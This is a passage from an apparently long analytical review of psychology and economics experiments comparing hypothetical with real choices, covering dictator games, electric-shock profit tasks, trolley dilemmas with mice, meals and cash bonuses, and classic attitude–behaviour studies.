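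This could mean that experiments understate hypothetical bias, because their "hypothetical" groups half expect to pay. The journal version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that this confusion may explain why hypothetical and real choices often look so similar. Its figures give some support, since people who read that the money was not real gave £2.03 out of £5, while those who read the word "hypothetical" gave £1.64. But the £1.64 is puzzling, because the hypothetical group in the earlier £5 experiment had given £2.05. Perhaps asking people about real payment just before they chose made them think about it. The 41p difference between the two hypothetical groups is nearly as large as the 48p gap between hypothetical and real choices that the researchers set out to explain.

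Mitani and Hanaki's results also bear on effect agreement. Raising the sum from 100 to 1,000 yen lowered hypothetical giving by 7 percentage points and real giving by 16. The direction was the same, but a researcher using only the hypothetical answers would have underestimated the effect by more than half. With about 100 people in each group, however, chance could account for the difference between 7 and 16. A researcher who tested only the 100-yen version would have seen a gap of only 3 points between hypothetical and real giving, and might have concluded that real money was unnecessary.

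Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows why this inference fails in general. Most comparisons of real and hypothetical choices give everyone the same task and test whether the averages differ. But most modern experiments measure the effect of some change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food. A difference in averages does not show whether hypothetical choices distort that effect. Testing for that distortion requires running the experiment with and without the label, for both real and hypothetical choices. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that allowed this test and found that the difference in averages was often a poor guide to the distortion in effects, and was sometimes in the opposite direction.

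### Keeping money while someone else gets shocks

Dictators in these games deprive a stranger of a few pounds at most. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people a chance to profit from someone else's pain. People had to weigh harm to someone else against their own gain, unlike in a trolley dilemma or the version with mice that Bostyn and colleagues staged.

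Each participant, called the Decider, met the Receiver, who posed as another volunteer but worked with the researchers. The Decider tried a mild electric shock, then went to another room with a real £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, the Decider could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock to the Receiver. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock, and spending nothing let through the strongest one. After choosing, the Decider watched the Receiver's hand react on video. The shocks in the videos were real, but the researchers had recorded them beforehand. At the end, the computer would multiply any remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so someone who kept everything could leave with as much as £200.

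Twenty people made these choices for real, and 26 others read a short description and said what they would do. The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, but the people choosing for real kept £12.52, about eight times as much. All 20 kept some of the money, whereas only 7% of the readers said they would.

FeldmanHall and colleagues had asked another 88 people to predict the result. Like the readers, most of them misjudged such situations, with 74% wrongly predicting that people would inflict less harm when the money and shocks were real.

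The eightfold gap is a little misleading, because the ratio is only about 2.5 when measured by money spent to protect the Receiver. The readers said they would spend £18.47, and the Deciders spent £7.48. That ratio is close to the mean Murphy and colleagues found for willingness to pay, though well above their median.

Some of the gap could also come from the form of the question, which differed between the two groups. Real Deciders made 20 graded choices and could compromise, for instance by paying 40p a round. Readers of the description were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money. Their reported mean of £1.53 and standard deviation of £5.43 are what would result if two readers kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. A reader willing to pay about half to reduce the pain would have had no natural way to say so, and might well have chosen to stop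 the shocks.

The second experiment goes some way towards separating these influences. FeldmanHall and colleagues added three hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one:

| Version | People | What participants experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | Read an outline and gave an answer |
| Enriched description | 63 | Read a longer account with more detail |
| Round by round | 18 | Made all 20 choices on a computer, with imaginary money and shocks |
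| Near-real | 15 | Also met the Receiver and felt the sample shock |
| Real | 20 | Also had the £20 and saw the shocks on video |

People kept significantly more money at each step from the short description to the near-real version. In the near-real version they kept about as much as the real Deciders, even though they knew they would get none of it and nobody would feel a shock. With groups of 15 and 20, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of about £3, so we can't conclude that the two are equal. But £3 is small compared with the £11 gap between the short description and the real decisions.

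This result suggests that a hypothetical question can predict behaviour reasonably well if respondents go through the choice in detail, and that a typical short vignette is a bad way to ask. The enriched description was still only text, but it produced significantly different answers from the short one, so at least part of the improvement didn't require a laboratory.

Even the 15 participants who believed most firmly in the shocks kept an average of £11.75, which makes it less likely that the real Deciders kept the money because they saw through the deception and thought nobody was suffering. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. One participant who knew about Stanley Milgram's experiments, which used fake shocks, reasoned that researchers were no longer allowed to do that, so these shocks must be real.

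Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* describes a related experiment in which participants made the choices inside a brain scanner, and 96% gave shocks for cash. They kept £15.77 on average when they saw only the Receiver's hand and £11.55 when they also saw the face. People who only judged what they would do said they would keep about £4. Real choices were much more selfish in both cases, but seeing the face reduced the amount kept by about a fifth of the £20, an effect that a written description would have had trouble conveying.

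### When people behave better than they predict

If people always overstated their goodness, researchers could correct for it by marking the answers down. Some evidence fits this pattern. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students about a coming charity daffodil sale. 83% predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. Only 43% did. The students had overestimated their peers' buying by 13 percentage points and their own by 40.

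In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) found that people can also behave more morally than they predict. Students taking a maths test on a computer learned that, because of a fault, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer, so they could cheat with little fear of discovery. They cheated less than a separate group, who only heard about the test, predicted they themselves would. Bodily arousal, measured by signs such as heart rate, was stronger in those facing the real temptation and statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in cheating.

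The mistake has practical consequences, including in legal cases. People make moral judgements and predictions about future behaviour throughout a case, according to a 2012 account of the research in The Jury Expert, a journal of the American Society of Trial Consultants. Jurors asked to imagine themselves in a defendant's position might be too harsh because they think they would have resisted, or too lenient because they think anyone would have given in.

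Economics experiments also sometimes find that people are more selfish in hypothetical choices than in ones with real stakes. In Mitani and Hanaki's experiment, people dividing an imaginary 10,000 yen gave 16% to UNICEF, while people with a 1% chance of having their decision carried out gave 23%. The difference was statistically significant, though it's hard to see why such a small chance of payment should make people more generous.

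### Why the error changes direction

The most familiar explanation for the gap is that people want to look good. This fits the daffodils and the shocks, since promising to buy flowers or spare a stranger pain is free. It doesn't fit the maths test, where people said they would behave worse than those who took it did. It also doesn't easily explain FeldmanHall's near-real version. Participants, like the readers of the short description, could have promised to protect the Receiver without losing any money, but they said they would keep most of it. If a wish to look good explained the whole gap, meeting the Receiver should have made their promises more generous.

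Another possible explanation is that people fail to account for feelings they don't have when they answer. George Loewenstein calls this a *hot–cold empathy gap*. Someone calmly reading a hypothetical question isn't tempted by the £20 or uneasy about being about to cheat. This explanation can account for errors in both directions, and the arousal recorded during the maths test supports it. But it predicts the direction only if we know beforehand which feeling will be stronger. In the shock experiment, most of the 88 people who made predictions expected sympathy for a person in pain to outweigh greed.

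FeldmanHall and colleagues favour missing detail as the explanation for why hypothetical and real choices differ. They argue that people given a bare vignette have to imagine the situation, and fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt others, while more detail brings their other motives to mind. Their second experiment directly supports this. Since nobody in the near-real version had money or saw a shock, it also suggests that real consequences matter less than a full picture of the situation. However, the added detail came with changes in the form of the question and with a face-to-face meeting, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. We also can't tell from missing detail alone whether people will be too optimistic or too pessimistic about themselves.

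People misjudge themselves in all these cases, but that explains little unless we know what they get wrong. Epley and Dunning's students estimated fairly accurately how many people buy daffodils, but failed to apply that knowledge to themselves. A survey that asks what *most people* would do may therefore predict behaviour better than one that asks what the respondent would do. The shock experiment is a reason not to rely on this, since most people there mispredicted others too.

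The studies also differ in whether behaving well required action. Students had to buy a daffodil and Deciders had to spend money to weaken the shocks, but students taking the maths test had to act only if they wanted to cheat. In all three studies, people did less than they had predicted, whether the action was good or bad. This pattern may be a coincidence, because none of the studies varied whether good behaviour required action, and it would explain only part of the shock result. An easy way to test it would be to make people press a key to *avoid* seeing the answers.

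### Correcting the answers

Economists have tried several ways to close the gap between hypothetical and real choices. The best-known is the *cheap-talk script*, which warns respondents about hypothetical bias before they answer. *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999) introduced the script in experiments where groups voted on whether everyone should contribute money to a public good. With a long script, hypothetical votes were statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

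Later results were less consistent. When John List tried a script in auctions of sports cards, it removed the bias among ordinary collectors but not among experienced ones. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that scripts work better for public goods, when there is more bias to remove, and when combined with other remedies or with reminders about the respondent's budget. In some studies, a script may therefore have seemed to fail because the answers were already nearly right.

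In an *honesty oath*, respondents swear or sign a promise to tell the truth. Jacquemet, Joule, Luchini and Shogren (2013), in *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, used one before an auction in which participants bid for the protection of dolphins. The oath reduced very high bids, but it also reduced the number of zero bids from people who seemed to be opting out. Because these changes move the average in opposite directions, the change in the average understates the oath's effect.

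Researchers can also try to convince respondents that a survey is consequential. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports that in Penn and Hu's review this reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. The magazine describes the technique as emphasising the importance of honest answers, which is weaker than the condition Carson and Groves set out, because a respondent can agree that honesty is important and still doubt that anyone will act on the survey. Researchers can hardly use the technique with trolley problems.

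With *certainty adjustment*, researchers ask people who say yes how sure they are, and count only the confident answers. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that this can remove the bias completely, but that it can also overcorrect. Overcorrection can happen because the researcher has to choose how confident a yes must be to count. A threshold of 7 out of 10 may be right for one survey and too strict for another, and the researcher can't tell which without real choices to compare.

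Murphy and colleagues tried to estimate the average effect across such techniques. In one version of their model, the techniques reduced the ratio of stated to actual values by about a quarter. In another version, which differed only in how it classified the participants and setting, the effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Later reviews report stronger effects and draw on more studies, but their figures are also averages over very different surveys.

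Nearly all this evidence concerns levels, and a remedy that corrects the level can leave the ranking of people unchanged or make it worse. The simplest correction, dividing every stated amount by two, leaves the correlation with real behaviour exactly where it was. What a script does depends on who changes their answer. Take again the invented case in which 80 of 100 people say they would help and 40 do, all of them from among the 80. The correlation was 0.41. Suppose a script persuades half of the 80 to say no, and that helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to change their minds:

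| | Helps | Does not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes after the script | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Says no after the script | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Forty people now say they would help and forty people help, so the answers match the overall rate of helping exactly. But the correlation between individual answers and behaviour has fallen to 400/2,400, or about 0.17, because the script has led as many helpers as non-helpers to change their answer from yes to no.

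Certainty adjustment has a better chance of improving both the level and the correlation, because confidence differs from person to person. If 30 of the 40 people who are sure of their yes go on to help, and 10 of the remaining 60 do, the predicted number of helpers again matches the actual number, and the correlation rises to 1,400/2,400, or about 0.58. Testing whether confidence separates helpers from non-helpers this well requires studies that record both answers and acts from the same people. One difficulty with these studies is that people who have just said what they would do may try to be consistent, which Murphy and colleagues suggest may be why they found less bias in them.

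Having people swear to answer truthfully, or telling them their answers may have real consequences, could also make the ranking of people by their answers closer to their ranking by behaviour, if it mainly changes the answers of those who were exaggerating. Evidence that the average answer matches average behaviour doesn't establish this.

The script has another limitation for moral questions, because it includes a warning about which way people are likely to be wrong. That helps with willingness to pay, which people usually overstate. But if Teper and her colleagues had warned their forecasters that people tend to overestimate their own virtue, the forecasters would presumably have predicted even more cheating and been further from the truth. FeldmanHall and colleagues instead gave people more detail about the choice, which requires no assumption about the direction of the error.

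## Trolley-style dilemmas with real shocks and real money

The person deciding in a sacrificial dilemma has nothing to gain, unlike in FeldmanHall's experiment. Researchers have staged these dilemmas with harms short of death, such as electric shocks, lost meals and lost one-dollar bonuses. Several teams first gave the same people ordinary hypothetical dilemmas, which makes it possible to test both rank agreement and level agreement.

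### Five mice or one

Bostyn and his colleagues gave 208 students, from a pool of about 300, an online questionnaire with ten trolley-style dilemmas. For each dilemma, the students separately rated how appropriate the utilitarian and deontological options were, from 1 to 5. They also filled in several personality scales. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time, and faced the real choice.

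Each student saw a shock machine connected to two cages, with five mice in one and one in the other. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the background. When the time ran out, the experiment ended and no mouse got a shock.

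The other 83 students in the pool rated the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the laboratory set-up and said whether they would press the button. In the terms used so far, the ratings are judgements, these students' answers about the button are intentions, and pressing it is an act.

Comparing the two groups tests level agreement. Of the readers, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed it, a larger difference than chance would readily produce (p = 0.017). Bostyn and his colleagues point out that this result fits poorly with the leading theory of such dilemmas, which attributes deontological choices, such as leaving the five to be shocked, to emotional reactions and utilitarian ones to deliberate reasoning. A live mouse ought to arouse more emotion than a described one, so under this theory a smaller share of the students than of the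 readers should have chosen to press the button.

It isn't clear how many students believed in the shocks. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would follow, they answered 55% on average. Only 12 had been completely certain, and 8 of those still reported some discomfort. The average discomfort was 5.34 on a seven-point scale. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, don't find these reports convincing evidence that students believed in the shocks. They suspect that Milgram's experiments are now so famous that students doubt a psychologist who says a shock machine is real.

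Bostyn and his colleagues got the same results when they repeated their analyses without the 12 most sceptical students, and they found no sign that the results depended on how sceptical a student was. Many of the remaining students were only half convinced, though. Even so, someone who thinks there is an even chance of a shock still has the usual reason to prefer one victim to five, so it is hard to see why doubt alone would make more people press the button.

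### Five meals or one

Colman and his co-authors had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems several years earlier, without deceiving anyone. In an experiment that they published in 2014, five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal already set aside for them. Participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. This too tests level agreement, and the gap between hypothetical and real choices had the opposite sign:

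| | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, students (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% |

People did less about the meals than they had predicted, as with the daffodils and the maths test. But they did more about the mice than they had predicted, so that pattern can't be a general rule.

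Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, suggest two reasons why the experiments might differ. The mice faced pain right in front of the student, while the children's loss would come weeks later on another continent. Also, the children would have had none of these meals without the experiment, so even the worst choice left them better off. Colman and colleagues add that people have different preferences about redistributing pain and redistributing money. They also think the hot–cold empathy gap could explain the result with the mice, since people tend to overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be, and a student may find pressing the button less distressing than expected.

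These explanations are all plausible, and neither experiment distinguishes between them. Using the mouse result to correct the British and Chinese answers would have moved them in the wrong direction.

The hypothetical answers about meals did correctly predict that British participants would be more willing to intervene than Chinese ones. But the difference was 18 percentage points in the hypothetical answers and 31 in the real choice.

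### Did the ten dilemmas predict who pressed the button?

Bostyn and his colleagues' best-known conclusion, that research with hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior", came from a test of rank agreement. Among the readers, those who rated utilitarian options as more appropriate in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (p = 0.03). Among the students who faced the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

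Psychological Science, which had published the experiment, later printed four commentaries on it and a reply by Bostyn and Roets. Two of the commentaries reanalysed the data. One of them pointed out that the original paper had tested whether 2.14 and 1.35 each differ from 1, but not whether they differ from each other. A result can be significant in one group and not in another, even when the groups are much alike, if one estimate falls just above the significance threshold and the other falls below it.

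The published figures are enough to check this. Dividing the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by the logarithm's standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between samples, gives a number called *z*. By convention, a result is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| | Odds ratio | Logarithm | z | Standard error | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
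| Imagined mice | 2.14 | 0.76 | 2.17 | 0.35 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Real mice | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The two ranges overlap for most of their length. The logarithms differ by 0.46, which is less than one standard error of the difference (√(0.35² + 0.36²), or about 0.50). In the commentary, a single model fitted to both groups gave a similar result, with p = 0.32 for the difference. In that model, approval of utilitarian options predicted the choice across the two groups combined (odds ratio 1.68, p = 0.03).

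Bostyn and Roets accept the point but warn against reading too much into it. With 275 people, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. They give the example of a drug company that tests a new cancer drug in a large trial, finds no effect, and then pools the data with a small trial of radiotherapy, which works. The pooled treatments look effective and the two trials don't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the drug works as well as radiotherapy.

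That is a good argument against saying that hypothetical answers predict real and imagined choices equally well. It doesn't support the original conclusion, which depends on the group with real mice having been large enough to show that the association is weak or absent. Bostyn and Roets also argue that it was, calculating that this group had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one among the readers.

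The published results suggest a much lower figure. If the true odds ratio for the real choice had been 2.14 (a log odds ratio of 0.76), the experiment's standard error of 0.36 would have given an average *z* of 2.1, barely above the threshold, and the result would have been significant only a little more than half the time. The estimate was so imprecise partly because only about 31 of the 192 students left the five mice to be shocked, which left little variation for an earlier answer to predict.

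### Bayes factors and the difference score

Bostyn and his colleagues had also supported their conclusion with a *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Theirs was 5.61 in favour of no association between the ten ratings and the real choice. But a Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes that the rival hypothesis predicts, and here that hypothesis gave a probability of about 40% to odds ratios above 12 or below one twelfth. A hypothesis that gives so much probability to very large effects predicts a modest one badly, so the comparison favours "no association" even if a modest association exists.

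The other commentary that reanalysed the data objected to how the original analysis used the ratings. Participants in most studies judge only whether the utilitarian action is acceptable, which makes them weigh it against the alternative. These students had rated both options separately, so the natural predictor of their choice is the difference between the two ratings. Someone who gives the utilitarian option a 4 and the deontological one a 2 scores +2. With this score as the predictor, the odds ratio for the real choice was 1.56 (p = 0.077), and the Bayes factor was 0.95, which favours neither hypothesis.

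Bostyn and Roets reply that a difference score loses information, because a student who finds both options highly appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate. The two ratings also vary to different degrees, so subtracting one from the other gives them unequal influence on the score. In the leading theory, the two inclinations are independent. The original analysis had already included both ratings as separate predictors, so the difference score couldn't explain anything more.

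Both sides have a point about the score, but their disagreement matters less than it seems. An odds ratio of 1.56 with *z* = 1.77 has a plausible range of about 0.95 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with no association and with a fairly useful one under either way of combining the ratings. Since both scores are reasonable, a conclusion that holds under only one of them is weak evidence.

Even a clear difference between the two groups would have been hard to interpret, because the groups differed in more than whether the mice were real. The students in the laboratory had rated the ten dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. The readers apparently rated the dilemmas and responded to the imagined mice in the same sitting, so they could remember their ratings and try to be consistent. For the readers, both tasks also involved reading about a situation and giving an answer.

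The ten ratings did predict some of what the students felt. For each extra point of approval for utilitarian options, students doubted their real decision 0.6 points less on the seven-point scale and felt 0.7 points less uncomfortable. Among those who pressed the button, students who approved more also pressed it sooner. A student may press the button, as nearly everyone does, and still show through hesitation and unease how strongly they object to sacrificing one mouse for five.

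Bostyn and a larger team have since repeated the experiment in *Hypothetical Judgment and Real-Life Decision-Making in Sacrificial Dilemmas* (*Collabra: Psychology*, 2025). In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson cites the replication when he describes the results with mice as mixed.

### Human volunteers

The mouse study left open whether people would treat other people the same way. Testing this with humans was a better answer than Bostyn and his colleagues' earlier argument that people treat animals much as they treat human out-groups. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology in 2025, reports two studies with 794 participants in total. In each, three people who worked with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. The shocks were real this time, painful but safe, and two of the three would get one unless the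 participant chose to have the third person shocked instead.

Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including a classic trolley problem and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. The experiment therefore tests rank agreement between what people said and what they later did. Testing level agreement would require a group that only imagined the three volunteers.

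The hypothetical answers predicted the real choices "moderately", according to the paper's abstract, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for the magazine Psyche. Psychologists often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate and one of about 0.1 small. Suppose half the participants approved of utilitarian options and half of all participants chose to shock the single volunteer. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of those who approved would make that choice, compared with 35% of the others. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be 55% and 45%. A correlation of either size would be useful to a psychologist comparing large groups, but wouldn't justify much confidence about a particular person.

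After the first choice, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same decision again. About a third changed their choice. In an earlier version of the paper by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 35% of 438 participants did so. According to Bostyn's essay, knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second.

Two thirds of the participants could choose the same way twice even if their first choice did not predict their second. If 80% choose to shock the single volunteer on each occasion, and the two choices are unrelated, then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, will switch by chance, and the other 68% will choose the same way twice.

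A real choice predicted the next real choice no better than chance, while answers to a questionnaire two weeks earlier had at least some connection with behaviour. It would therefore be unfair to blame all of the unpredictability on hypothetical questions. However, the second choice was not a simple repetition of the first, because someone had already suffered, and many of those who switched did so to spread the pain evenly. One participant reported deliberately choosing the opposite of what they had chosen the first time.

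Others gave reasons outside the usual contrast between utilitarian and deontological options. Some thought that two people who get a shock together can comfort each other, which makes the lone volunteer's pain worse. Some said that fate had decided who sat where, and didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Respondents who read a short vignette about strangers on a track have little occasion to think of these reasons, and a score for "utilitarian" answers doesn't record them. A participant who shocks the pair because they can comfort each other gets the same score as one who refuses on principle to harm anybody.

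A single act depends on many passing considerations, so some researchers observe people repeatedly. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict behaviour rather mixed, and attributes this partly to studies that used one dilemma and one act. It describes a 2022 registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before researchers collect data. American online workers predicted a series of coin flips and reported their own success. They got a reward for each correct prediction, so they could earn more by lying.

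The researchers compared this dishonesty with answers to many dilemmas, from which they estimated each person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and general preference for doing nothing. This design also tests rank agreement, and both measures are much less noisy than a single button press. But it is a harder test of the dilemmas, because lying for money is a different kind of conduct from sacrificing one person for several.

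### Switch and footbridge with real consequences

Some defenders of trolley problems care less about how people differ from one another than about how answers differ between the switch and footbridge cases. The relevant test for them is effect agreement, which is whether real choices differ between the two cases in the same way as hypothetical ones.

Colman and colleagues used the Ugandan meals again in an experiment published in 2015, this time with an animation on a screen. In the standard version, participants could click a switch to save five children's meals, but one other child would lose a meal. In the footbridge version, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. As in hypothetical studies, more people judged the action permissible in the standard version, but the number who carried it out did not differ significantly between the two versions.

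*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* made a similar comparison with the shocks. To redirect the shock, some participants had to walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder, while others could do it from a distance. This made no significant difference to what people chose.

The warning about comparing significant with non-significant results applies here too, and Colman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the effect on actions to be zero. The experiment with shocks is the stronger evidence. If the researchers divided the 438 participants in the first version about equally, they would probably have detected a gap of 15 percentage points or more. The two experiments used different harms, and neither found the contrast in real choices, although it is easy to find in judgements.

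Neither experiment copied the footbridge case exactly. Dragging a photograph takes about as much physical effort as clicking a switch and involves no contact. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder does involve contact, but the volunteer's body doesn't stop the shock the way the man on the footbridge stops the train. If people object to using a person as a tool rather than to touching them, the shock experiment left out the feature they object to.

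Colman and colleagues also found that participants who judged the action right were more likely to carry it out. The judgement and the act concerned the same real situation, so this doesn't show that answers about an imaginary situation would predict behaviour as well. In another of their experiments, where the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings, people's moral judgements differed between the hypothetical and real versions. So real stakes may change what people think is right, as well as whether they act on it.

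### One-dollar bonuses

Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems about life and death four to five years earlier, and gave them a version in which a runaway train destroys money. Psychologists usually leave a few weeks at most between the questionnaire and the behaviour. His earlier experiment with Masclet, published in 2019, found that hypothetical trolley answers predicted antisocial choices with real payoffs in a different task. Both experiments test rank agreement between hypothetical answers and behaviour.

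In the 2026 experiment, each participant had a $1 bonus. Pictures showed bags of money on a main track and a side track, each bag representing another participant's bonus. A train would destroy the bags on the main track unless the participant pulled a lever to divert it to the side track. The 15 scenarios had up to five bags on each track. Dickinson later grouped participants at random, picked one scenario for each group and carried out one member's decision, which could not affect that member's own bonus.

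He sorted real choices in five ways and asked whether people who had made the corresponding hypothetical choices were more likely to fall into each category:

| Real choice | Increase in probability if the hypothetical choice had been similar | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| At least once did nothing when pulling the lever would have saved more bonuses | 18 points | 0.035 |
| At least once pulled the lever when it saved no more bonuses than it destroyed | 13 points | 0.072 |
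| At least once pulled the lever when it destroyed more bonuses than it saved | 5 points | not significant |
| Kept losses to a minimum in all 12 scenarios with unequal numbers | 13 points | 0.003 |
| Kept losses to a minimum in all 6 of these with bags on both tracks | 7 points | 0.058 |

A *one-tailed* test counts only results in the predicted direction, which halves the *p* value. Dickinson registered his predictions in advance, so using one is defensible. With the more usual two-tailed test, only the result for all 12 scenarios would be significant.

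It is impressive that some association survives for four or five years and carries over from dilemmas about deaths to choices about money. But the last two rows of the table show that its strength depends on which scenarios are included. The earlier answers predicted little when there were victims on both tracks, which is what makes a trolley problem a dilemma. The stronger result includes scenarios with an empty track, where nobody has to lose anything. Choosing to destroy three people's bonuses in those scenarios doesn't express an objection to utilitarianism.

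Few people made such choices. Dickinson's percentages for two halves of his sample imply that 261 of the 301 participants minimised losses in all six scenarios with bags on both tracks. Only about 14 ever did nothing when pulling the lever would have saved more bonuses, so the 18 points in the first row depend on very few people. Some of them may have been spiteful, and others may just have been careless in both studies.

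Dickinson repeated the analysis with five broad personality traits added, but this can't serve as a check on the main result because the appendix table evidently contains a copying error. It lists the same coefficient (0.23) and standard error (0.20) for every kind of past choice and every outcome.

The stakes were also very low, because participants risked only small sums of other people's money. People may behave differently when there is more to lose, as the dictator games with £1 and £5 suggest.

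### Personality and real choices

In the mouse experiment, students' approval of utilitarian options in the ten hypothetical dilemmas showed the familiar link with antisocial traits. It correlated at 0.24 with psychopathic traits and at −0.14 with concern for others. It also correlated at 0.23 with enjoyment of hard thinking. Neither these traits nor empathy for mice significantly predicted whether a student pressed the button, although students with more empathy for mice felt more uncomfortable.

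Bostyn and his colleagues infer that people who made the utilitarian choice in the laboratory acted out of genuine concern for the greater good. This goes further than the results allow, because the researchers didn't give the personality scales to the students who only imagined the mice. Nobody knows whether the traits would also have predicted the hypothetical choice.

Traits should also correlate more weakly with the real choice than with answers to the dilemmas. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of 0.24 with the dilemma answers. Suppose the ten dilemmas had predicted the real choice with a correlation of 0.21, about what Bostyn and Roets estimate for the imagined choice. If psychopathic traits affected the real choice only through whatever the dilemmas measure, their correlation with it would be 0.24 × 0.21, or about 0.05. Researchers would need roughly 3,100 participants to have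 a good chance of detecting that, and the laboratory experiment had 192.

Dickinson could compare hypothetical and real choices by the same people. In his earlier study, "dark" traits such as sadism and narcissism had predicted immoral hypothetical choices, and "light" traits such as faith in humanity had predicted utilitarian ones. He registered the prediction that the same would hold for real bonuses, but it didn't. Light traits didn't predict the real choices. Among the half of participants with darker traits, 2.6% did nothing at least once when pulling the lever would have saved more bonuses, compared with 6.8% of the other half. This is the opposite of what he had expected, but the difference is between 4 people and 10, and the association was no longer significant once he took other personality traits into account. Participants with darker traits had also reported being in a better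 mood after the imaginary deaths, but this association didn't appear with real money.

Dark traits thus predicted hypothetical choices, and hypothetical choices predicted some real ones, but dark traits didn't predict immoral real choices. These results are consistent, because if the first two associations are weak, the one between traits and real choices can be too weak to detect. A finding that people with certain traits give certain answers about trolleys is therefore poor evidence that they would act on those answers.

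Scores on a cognitive reflection test, six puzzles with tempting wrong answers, did predict all five of Dickinson's outcomes. People who solved more of the puzzles made fewer immoral choices and more utilitarian ones with real money. Unlike the dark and light traits, which were self-reported, this score measures performance. But people who check a tempting answer are also less likely to misread which track has the money on it, so the test may have predicted attention to the pictures as much as concern for the other participants.

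## How strongly questionnaire scores can predict behaviour

Social psychologists have long studied whether *attitudes* predict behaviour. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as the church, an ethnic group or cheating, and researchers score it much as they score values on a questionnaire. By 1970 many social psychologists doubted that attitude scores predicted behaviour at all. Later work showed that the scores can predict behaviour quite well, but only certain kinds of behaviour.

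### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all of them, asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

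This is a very large failure of level agreement between intentions and acts. We can't infer anything about rank agreement from it, because there was only one refusal, which left almost no variation in behaviour for the letters to predict. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) also repeats Dillehay's objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. And the letter was about a whole ethnic group, whereas the clerk at the desk saw two particular people accompanied by an American academic.

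LaPiere may have meant to warn against mistaking questionnaire answers for attitudes, rather than to show that attitudes are useless. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue for this reading in *Attitudes versus actions* and say that readers have commonly misinterpreted him. LaPiere complained that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation", a line Sechrest (2010) quotes in *Not all attitudes are created equal*.

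Howerton and colleagues ran a modern version of LaPiere's study in 2012. Bed-and-breakfast owners declined or ignored more emailed honeymoon requests from men with male partners than from heterosexual men. When the researchers telephoned a different sample of owners, all of them accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. Ajzen and colleagues treat this as a replication of LaPiere, but an owner who receives such an email presumably believes it comes from a real customer. The study therefore compares refusing someone at a distance with refusing them directly, and some of the gap LaPiere found may have had the same cause.

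Other early studies did test whether attitudes and behaviour ranked people in the same order. In 1937 Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests over the semester. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed at least 45 studies comparing attitudes with behaviour. He found that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", and doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

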